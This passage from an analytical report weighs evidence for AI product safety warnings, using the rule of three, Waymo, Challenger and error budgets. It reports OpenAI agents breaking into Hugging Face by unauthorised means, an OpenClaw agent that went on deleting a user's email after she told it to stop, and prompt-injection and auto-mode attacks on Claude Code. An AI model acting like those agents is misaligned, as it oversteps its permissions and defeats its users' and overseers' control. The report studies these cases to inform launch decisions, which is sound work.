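OpenAI's business grew in the same months. Its reported run rate was above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, though the second figure came from unnamed sources and the increase is suspiciously large for seven weeks. Even if the true growth was much smaller, customers don't seem to have left because of the break-in. It didn't harm them, but Hugging Face had to deal with an attack from a test it hadn't agreed to join.

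Critics who said that agents need strict limits on network access had identified the right safeguard. But many public warnings about agents concerned prompt injection, and no outside attacker was involved here. The agents were pursuing the task OpenAI had set them, but by means it hadn't allowed. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the warning came from OpenAI's own tests and was decisive, at least for the planned release. It is not yet clear whether OpenAI can contain its agents well enough to keep selling them safely.

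### Which causes made companies stop

Companies respond quickly to poor economics because they can see the losses in their own accounts, without a regulator or critic pointing them out. Zillow closed its home-buying business within weeks of pausing purchases, and GitHub changed Copilot's price when heavy users began to cost more than they paid.

Wrong output has had less consistent results. It ended the public demonstration of Galactica but not ChatGPT, and it led Klarna to hire people while keeping its assistant. McDonald's and Klarna could both easily return work to people because their staff had done it before. Their customers also complained directly to the company that could fix the problem, whereas a person who gets a false answer from ChatGPT may never find out that it's false.

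Data exposure has been the problem least likely to stop a product. Lovable and OpenClaw both stayed available after researchers found private data exposed. In Lovable's case, the people whose data was exposed often weren't customers, so they had no purchase to cancel.

Unauthorised actions by AI agents are harder to ignore when the victim is a company that can investigate them. Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a smaller organisation without a security team, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that it had failed to isolate them.

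The severity of the harm doesn't predict very well which products companies withdraw. McDonald's switched off a system that typically failed by getting food orders wrong, while services that helped people publish insecure medical databases kept growing.

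## What does a period without disaster show?

Several products in this report have gone months or years without the disaster that critics described. The products' supporters can cite this as evidence that the warnings were wrong. That evidence is stronger if a product had many chances to fail and if someone would have noticed a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose an attack on an AI system succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* independent attempts all fail. The probability of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, we set this probability to 5%:

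(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run this long without a disaster would happen less than 5% of the time.

The rule works poorly for very small samples. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact limit, which at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Their example is a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with an additional treatment and none loses hearing, a researcher can be 90% confident that the rate with the combination is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but not nearly enough to show that the combination is safe.

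We can apply the rule of three to two records from earlier sections, the 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude Code and the 6,000 emails to the OpenClaw agent Fiu. No attack succeeded in either case.

| Record | What we count as independent | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code test | 720 attempts | 0.42% |
| Claude Code test | 72 scenarios | 4.2% |
| Emails to Fiu | 6,000 emails | 0.05% |
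| Emails to Fiu | 2,000 senders | 0.15% |

The two limits for Claude Code differ tenfold because the testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. A model that resists an attack once will probably resist it on the next nine runs too, so we learn less from those runs than we would from nine new attacks. The right limit is somewhere between the two. The same goes for the emails, since one person's third attempt often resembles their first.

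Even the lower limit for Claude Code is compatible with a lot of harm. If users' agents encountered 100,000 attacks like those in the test, a success rate of 0.42% would mean about 420 successful attacks, and 4.2% would mean about 4,200. The true rate could also be zero, but we can't determine whether it is from 720 failed attempts.

### Attackers don't choose at random

The rule of three also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for accidents, but attackers can construct an input to produce the result they want (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*).

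Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of attack on an agent, of which 999 never work and one works 80% of the time. An attack chosen at random succeeds only 0.08% of the time, well below the 0.42% limit. A test of 72 kinds chosen at random would have about a 93% chance of missing the one that works. Even though the limit on the average rate is correct, an attacker who finds that one will succeed 80% of the time and can publish it for others to use.

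Something like this happened in August 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic published the result of the 720 attempts. Willison described Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode running Opus 5, one of the models in that test. Rehberger claimed the attack worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's command.

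A reader then pointed out that the model never obeyed any hidden instructions, so the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, and Willison agreed. Anthropic's figure of zero may therefore be accurate for the attacks it tested. Rehberger succeeded with a different kind of attack, and a criminal would also try attacks outside the test.

A record also goes out of date when the product changes. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research's attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while noting that its published figures apply only to Claude Code. People use the other apps for different work and will expose them to different attacks, so the coding record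 is weaker evidence there.

### How many miles without a death?

Cars don't usually face an opponent who is looking for their weaknesses, so the rule of three suits them better. Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

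Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. If driverless cars were as deadly as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

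Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance they calculated. But their calculation required that no one die over those miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a given driver didn't cause, so we can't leave these crashes out.

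With three deaths, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.75, and the distance needed rises to about 710 million miles. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once no matter how many vehicles were in the crash. Still, Waymo's record can't yet show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Peter Bishop suggested a way around this problem in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), a mailing-list reply to the report. He would count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from being fatal. Crashes are common enough that about a million miles could be sufficient. Kalra and Paddock likewise found that a few million miles could be enough when counting crashes or injuries, if none occurred.

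Researchers have since judged Waymo in roughly this way. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the US car insurers' research institute studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, though, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, which could be chance but doesn't show in the overall average.

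Crash counts can show whether driverless cars are less deadly than human drivers only if their crashes are about equally likely to kill. Cruise's worst accident shows how a count can miss differences in severity, because a table of crashes would list it as one crash and omit that the car dragged a pedestrian.

Raw crash counts can also make a product look worse than it is. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, but the company had put many more cars on the road. In 82 of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

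### Rare losses and shared losses

A good safety record is least informative when most of the expected harm comes from a single rare event. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. It causes $100 million of harm a year on average, but has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without a loss.

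More users shorten this wait only if their losses are independent. If ten million people use an assistant for a year, and each could lose their data separately, they provide ten million user-years of evidence. But if a flaw in the model they share or a malicious update would make them all lose it together, they provide closer to one year of evidence.

Human drivers mostly fail separately, since one person falling asleep at the wheel doesn't cause others to do the same. Clubic reports that Waymo has more than 4,000 cars, and a bad software update could affect many of them on the same day. Cruise recalled hundreds of cars because of a single fault. The worm that Willison imagined would also harm many programmers, because each infected programmer would pass it on to others. Every uneventful day that a programmer spends with an agent is good evidence about accidents on that computer, but little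 evidence about an attack of this kind.

### Near misses

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials knew of a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and repeatedly approved flights anyway. On Vaughan's account, NASA staff had examined damage to the seals after earlier flights and gradually come to regard it as an acceptable risk because the shuttles kept coming back.

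The shuttle had flown 24 times before this without losing a crew. By the exact version of the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk near 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe, so the clean record couldn't show who was right. The launch also took place in colder weather than any before it, and cold made the seals less flexible, so even a much longer record of warmer launches would have been poor evidence about the safety of this one.

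People inside an organisation may not notice how far its standards have slipped. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes a software company that lost perhaps half of its new hires within a year and whose staff considered this normal. This is an anecdote, but psychologists have found in experiments that people judge risky decisions too favourably when they happen to turn out well.

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Everyone read that the operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but that 8% of patients died from it. Participants rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when he had died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. When asked, participants said that the outcome shouldn't affect their rating.

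For a 2008 study of near misses, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley wrote three versions of a story in which a manager made the same questionable decisions on a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, escaped disaster only by luck in another, and failed in the third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They had treated a lucky escape as a sign of safety, although it was also evidence of real danger.

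These decisions were hypothetical and the participants had nothing at stake, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is among engineers. But software companies can misread their luck in the same way. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes an essay by Rehberger, who argues that AI companies have begun to trust the output of language models as if it were reliable. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human review. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

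This is a plausible description of the programmers who turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. But calling a change "deviance" assumes that the old safety rule was worth keeping, which needs separate evidence. In Anthropic's study, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than people reading the prompts did, so replacing the prompts with auto mode probably made programmers safer, unlike switching them off with nothing in their place.

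### When a clean record counts against a warning

In the same post, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection while there were no headline-grabbing examples of real economic harm. Someone who runs agents every day could reply that people may be right not to care. If millions of people use a product for years and large losses remain rare, that is also evidence about the risk, and if critics dismiss it, no safety record could disprove their warning.

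A period without disaster is good evidence against a warning of frequent disasters but weak evidence against a warning of rare ones. Suppose we start out thinking two views of a product are equally likely, one that it has a 10% chance of disaster each month and the other that it has a 0.1% chance. After two years without a disaster, the probability that the first view is right falls from 50% to about 8%. If the first view had instead put the chance at 1% a month, its probability would fall only to about 45%.

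Every six months, Willison forecast a headline-grabbing attack. If the chance had been 50% each time, six quiet periods in a row would have had a probability of only 1.6%, so his record is reasonable evidence that he overestimated how soon such an attack would come. He seems to have accepted part of this, since he acknowledged after the Fiu challenge that training had made such attacks harder.

A low number of harm reports is stronger evidence of safety when most victims would report the harm. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people say they haven't been burgled with one where only 10% have answered. Burglary must be rare in the first city if people answered truthfully, but it could be common in the second. For medical trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed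 and for how long.

A low number of reports is better evidence that AI agents rarely delete files than that they rarely let thieves copy them, because deletions are easier to notice. A company whose agent deletes its database will notice almost immediately, so if such reports are rare compared with the number of people using agents, the accidents probably are too. A thief who copies someone's emails leaves the originals in place, and the victim may never connect a later fraud with an AI assistant.

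A clean record can also result from safeguards elsewhere in the system. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that making a model resistant to attack is expensive and reduces its accuracy, and may be unnecessary if other design choices can remove the risk. A company that ships a model it knows attackers can fool may be making a sensible decision, for example if the model has no way to send data out. But the record depends on those safeguards staying in place. If the company later connects the model to email, we can infer very little about the new arrangement from its years without a theft.

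### Survivors and heeded warnings

Anyone who judges warnings by looking at famous products will conclude that critics are usually wrong, because products that failed early rarely become famous. Suppose engineers at 1,000 companies warn that their product has a flaw with a 30% chance each year of ruining the company, and every company ships anyway. After three years, about 343 companies are left. To someone who looks only at these survivors, all the warnings seem mistaken, but each company still has a 30% chance of ruin in the fourth year.

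Spectacular failures become famous too, so studying famous cases can also exaggerate the danger. Many people have heard of Cruise and Zillow Offers, while a flawed product that sold modestly for five years and hurt nobody attracts no attention. The cases in this report are mostly well known, so the share in which critics were right isn't an estimate of how often critics are right in general. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list every product that drew a serious warning in a given year, before knowing how any of them turned out, and then follow them all.

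A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many programs written in the twentieth century stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers warned about this for years, and companies and governments spent enormous sums finding and correcting the faulty code. There were few serious failures on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been a myth. But if the repairs worked, we would expect few failures.

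The lack of disaster doesn't prove that all the spending was necessary either. Some countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems. They may have benefited from corrections that software companies had already made for customers elsewhere, or depended less on the computers most at risk, but their experience still suggests that some of the work was excessive.

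A better way to judge a warning that people heeded is by what they found when they made the repairs. If a programmer finds and fixes an error in a payroll system that would have miscalculated everyone's pension, the warning was right even though no pensioner lost money. The same applies to agents. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to make Claude leak a user's name, home city and employer to a website. Anthropic said that it had already identified the problem, and it removed the ability Paul had used. The flaw was real even if no criminal exploited it before the fix and there are no victims to count.

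## How can one tell, before the outcome is known, whether a warning should stop a launch?

Before a launch there is no safety record, so the people deciding have to rely on the engineers' judgement, whatever tests they can run, and what they know about the product's design.

### When expert judgement deserves trust

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. The two psychologists mostly agreed, though they had expected not to, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions are often wrong and Klein had studied firefighters whose intuitions were often right.

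Some nurses in intensive care for newborns could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Infected babies show early signs, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. Long-term political forecasters have neither such signs nor quick feedback, and experienced experts did no better at it than people who read newspapers.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people become confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at a similar one. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

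Engineers' judgements about computing capacity meet both conditions well, since they can watch a system slow down as more people use it. So do judgements about common coding mistakes, such as a missing permission check, because a tester can make the forbidden request and immediately see whether it works. Judging how often attacks on a language model will succeed is harder. New models appear every few months, and what an expert learned from the old ones may no longer apply. This may be why Willison was surprised when 6,000 emails failed to fool the OpenClaw agent Fiu. Forecasts of when a disaster will happen, or whether customers will leave, deserve the least trust, even from a security researcher who is excellent at judging whether a flaw exists, because there are few past cases and the feedback is slow.

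People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and infected them because he didn't wash his hands in between. Programmers can be misled in a milder way by permission prompts, because if they approve every command and see no harm, they become more confident that approving is safe.

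These conditions apply to intuition. An engineer who has counted the failures doesn't need to rely on it.

### Asking for a working attack

Security researchers often judge a warning by whether its author can show the attack working. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* explains this norm, under which anyone who claims a product has a flaw should produce a proof of concept or leave. Without that requirement, a critic can build a reputation by listing everything that might go wrong, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. A critic can also easily invent an attack that sounds convincing to most programmers but fails on a small technical detail.

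In the essay's example, a critic worries that strangers could take over a network program written in C. If the critic and the developer only talk, they agree on a defence against an attack that wouldn't have worked. If the developer insists on a demonstration, the critic spends eight weeks building one, discovers that their first idea of the problem was wrong, and proposes a more relevant repair. A cleverer attacker still gets past that repair, but the two are now discussing a real attack.

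The lack of a demonstration doesn't prove that a product is safe. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that we can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Even a mathematical proof may not be enough. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) describes how researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, let information flow only where its security policy allowed. Five years later, the Spectre flaw in computer processors violated that property.

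Herley also concludes that if we can never show that a system is secure, we can't disprove a claim that some safeguard is necessary for security. This should make critics more careful. For example, years without an attack wouldn't refute the claim that an agent is insecure unless a person approves every command. Anthropic could test human approval only by asking the narrower question of how many dangerous commands people refuse.

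It is fair to demand that someone who says a particular attack works demonstrate it. But a company that says its product is safe is also making a claim, and critics can doubt that claim without having an attack of their own. For some harms, a simulation has to be enough, because nobody should have to delay a real patient's ambulance to show that a product could cause such a delay.

### Collingridge's dilemma

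Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to control. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his argument that a technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the later difficulty to people who have gained an interest in the technology's survival. Microsoft had this problem when customers relied on programs that needed full administrator privileges.

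Collingridge's dilemma is weaker for some AI products than for the nuclear power stations and irrigation schemes he studied. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made ChatGPT too flattering, though a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be mistakes. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs, so that people lose less by changing course. He also wanted society to keep other options open.

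### Six tests

We drew the six tests below from Collingridge's advice and the cases in earlier sections, and nobody has validated them. Kahneman and Klein offer some support for using a fixed list. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from treating the same information the same way each time. But a formula needs many similar past cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, and AI launches so far offer neither. The tests are therefore questions to ask, and adding up the answers wouldn't give a meaningful score.

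One test is whether the harm can be undone. If it can, the damage from a mistaken launch is roughly the money and effort needed to repair it. Air Canada could repay Jake Moffatt, but a company can't retrieve emails that a thief has copied. This test is too lenient when people could reverse the harm but don't, as with passengers who never claim a refund.

One test is whether the damage from a failure would be limited. A limit works even against failures that nobody predicted, so it helps when engineers can't agree on how likely a failure is. A presentation by Google engineers advises teams to limit the risk they take on and to prefer risks they can easily reverse. But many small losses can share one cause. Each site built with Lovable could expose only its own users' data, yet many sites had the same kind of weak database rule.

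A company can repair only the failures it knows about, so it should also ask whether anyone would notice a failure. People usually notice deleted data but often miss a theft. Noticing a failure doesn't help much if nobody can intervene, as Summer Yue found when her OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop.

If a product has an adversary, a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety, because attackers look for the worst case. But adversaries alone aren't enough reason to stop a launch. Criminals attack banks all the time, and online banking still works well for most people. People who profit from a system's errors without attacking it are also easy to overlook, like the homeowners who broke no rules when they sold overvalued houses to Zillow.

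One test is whether the people exposed to the risk agree to it and receive the gain. If they do, and they understand the risk, their decision to use the product is some evidence that it is worth the risk. If they don't, the company may be making money from an externality. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide in advance who counts as affected, and this test has the same weakness. It can also be too strict. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with Waymo's cars, but those cars have injured fewer people than we would expect human drivers to.

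The last test is whether the failure rate falls by a larger factor than use grows. Suppose a product causes 1,000 incidents a year. If its use grows tenfold while its failure rate falls fivefold, it will cause 2,000 a year, even though each use is much safer.

In February 2026, the number of skills on ClawHub, which are add-ons for OpenClaw, grew about 3.7-fold in about two weeks. The share that Koi classified as malicious fell from about 12% to 7.7%, but the number of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824. Koi may have become better at finding them, which would exaggerate the rise. Someone choosing a skill at random was less likely to pick a malicious one, but moderators had more than twice as many to remove.

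A rising total can also be misleading. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose as it added cars, but if those cars replaced human drivers who would have crashed more often, adding them made the roads safer.

The case for stopping a launch is strongest when a failure could do severe, permanent harm to people who haven't agreed to the risk, and the company can neither limit the damage nor count on detecting the failure in time. If it can limit the damage, a small release may be a good way to find out whether the warning is right.

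### Agreeing in advance on what would count as failure

Suppose an engineer warns that a new agent will destroy files that users can't recover, and a product manager replies that this will hardly ever happen. They can test their disagreement by making dated predictions and agreeing, before the launch, on what counts as a failure, who will count the failures, when the count will end, and what result would stop the release.

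If an engineer predicts a failure in more than 1 in 10,000 uses, about 30,000 uses without a failure would rule that out with 95% confidence, by the rule of three (the exact number is 29,956). A trial of 1,000 uses without a failure would be very weak evidence against the prediction, because about 90% of trials that small would find no failures even if the true rate were 1 in 10,000.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the longer trial would itself destroy files about three times on average. That may be acceptable if the company warns and compensates the users, but it wouldn't be if the expected harm were three deaths.

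A rule that allows no failures can also stop a good product. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 uses. A test of about 47,400 uses that allows one failure provides the same assurance, and would wrongly stop this product only about 8% of the time. The team has to choose its test before it sees the results. If it restarts the count after every failure without improving the product, it will eventually get 30,000 uses in a row without a failure by luck.

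A staged rollout lets a company collect this evidence without exposing everyone. The company releases the product to a small share of users and widens the release only if measured failures stay below a set limit. At 1,000 uses a day, a trial of 30,000 uses takes a month. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million would take about eight years, so a company has to address harm that rare by limiting the damage rather than counting failures.

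An error budget can continue the same discipline after launch. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the company uses one for its online services. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.99% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.01% is the budget. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them and still meet the target. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget is left. If they use it up, they pause releases while they make the service more reliable.

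Developers usually want to release quickly, while the engineers responsible for reliability want fewer changes. The budget is a number that both sides accepted before the argument began. Google acknowledges that the budget works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. In its introduction to the same subject, Google also describes developers who avoid launch reviews by calling their launches "flag flips" or "incremental updates". A stopping rule for an AI product should therefore cover every change that could affect users, including a new model behind the same interface.

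Error budgets are harder to apply to AI. A server can usually log a failed request, but it can't reliably detect a false answer from a chatbot. Failures also differ in severity. Google says that engineers should quickly fix a contacts service that sometimes fails to show profile pictures, but that taking the whole service down would be appropriate if it showed one user's private contacts to another. Brooker has called for tests of AI agents to record how severe each failure is as well as whether the agent passed. An AI product needs a separate budget for each kind of harm, and some of those budgets should be zero.

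A company's finances are a poor guide to how many failures to allow. In one of Google's examples, a service with $1 million in revenue raises its success rate from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the improvement is valued at $900, which is only the revenue the company gains. If the failures also cost other people money, the improvement is worth more to society.

A team can count only the failures someone has thought of, and Klein's premortem helps it think of more before a launch. Members imagine that the project has been a disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. They then read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. Kahneman and Klein recommend this partly because people in an organisation tend to stop voicing doubts once it has committed to a plan. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, adds that the exercise makes the team more alert to early signs of trouble.

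The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. *The premortem* describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. This doesn't show that their judgment improved, since the exercise might also lower confidence in a good plan. The same page quotes a claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. Kahneman and Klein make the more modest claim that people can think of more criticisms this way.

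### Applying the tests to four products

The table applies five of the tests to Galactica, Recall, Cruise and OpenClaw, using only what people knew around the time of release. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would take frequent screenshots so that users could search them later. Before the planned release, researchers showed that malware on the computer could copy this history, and Microsoft postponed the feature.

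| Test | Galactica | Recall | Cruise | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the harm be undone? | Usually | Not after a theft | Not after a serious injury | Not after a theft |
| Is the blast radius bounded? | Yes, for the online demonstration | No | Partly, since the cars share software | No |
| Will anyone notice failures? | Experts will | Often not | Yes, for crashes | Deletions, but often not thefts |
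| Is there an adversary? | Sometimes | Yes | Not usually | Yes |
| Do those exposed agree and gain? | Mostly | The user, at most | Passengers, but not pedestrians | The owner, but not people who write to the owner |

The table leaves out whether repair outpaces growth, because nobody could answer that before the products had been in use for a while. That test is more useful for deciding whether to expand a release.

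Galactica's online demonstration would have passed these tests, but Meta took it down after three days. The tests are about harm, and Galactica failed largely because it couldn't do what Meta had advertised. ChatGPT, released two weeks later, would have had much the same results. The tests do raise a concern about letting people download Galactica, because Meta couldn't undo that.

For Recall, the tests support the researchers. Microsoft later encrypted the history and turned the feature off by default. These changes reduced the damage a theft could do and gave users a real choice, but people whose private messages appeared on a user's screen still had no say in whether Recall saved them.

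The tests are least helpful with Cruise because Waymo would have received the same answers. The companies' crash rates differed, and regulators could have asked for that comparison before letting both expand. The table is also too reassuring about whether anyone would notice failures. Cruise's employees knew within hours that their car had dragged a woman, but the company didn't tell the regulators. It would be better to ask who will notice a failure and whether they have a reason to keep quiet about it.

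OpenClaw does badly on almost every test, so someone applying them strictly would have told Steinberger not to release it. The harm that users have described since then was mostly mild, which suggests that the tests were too strict, though nobody has counted the thefts. The tests also ignore how many people use a product. In November 2025, OpenClaw was one programmer's little-known experiment, and the danger grew as it became popular. Steinberger couldn't easily have limited it to a small group of users at first, because anyone can copy a free program.

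We chose the tests after learning what happened to these products, so even a perfect match with the outcomes would have been weak evidence that the tests work. To validate them, researchers would have to apply them to new launches, publish the answers, and wait for the results.

### Auto mode beyond Claude Code

Anthropic's decision in October 2026 to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans is a good test case because its outcome is not yet known. Users can usually restore an earlier version of a document, but they can't take back an email or, in many cases, a payment. The possible damage depends on which accounts the user has connected. A recipient may point out a misdirected email, but attackers will certainly attempt thefts, which the user may never notice. The user agrees to the risk and saves time, but the risk also falls on people whose messages are in the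 user's inbox and who haven't agreed to it.

Use of a product could easily grow faster than its safety improves. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research's attacks, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. If the number of similar attacks doubles as more people use auto mode, more will succeed than before the fix.

Taken alone, these answers favour a delay, but the tests don't compare a product with what it replaces. In Anthropic's coding experiment, people reading permission prompts missed most of the dangerous commands, so keeping the prompts could be worse than switching to auto mode.

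The evidence therefore supports a staged launch rather than a ban. Anthropic could still ask users for confirmation before payments and emails to new recipients, which should be rare enough that people read the prompts. It could also publish how often auto mode misses dangerous actions and blocks harmless ones in each app. A reasonable stopping rule would be to stop making auto mode the default in any app where it misses as many dangerous actions as people do.
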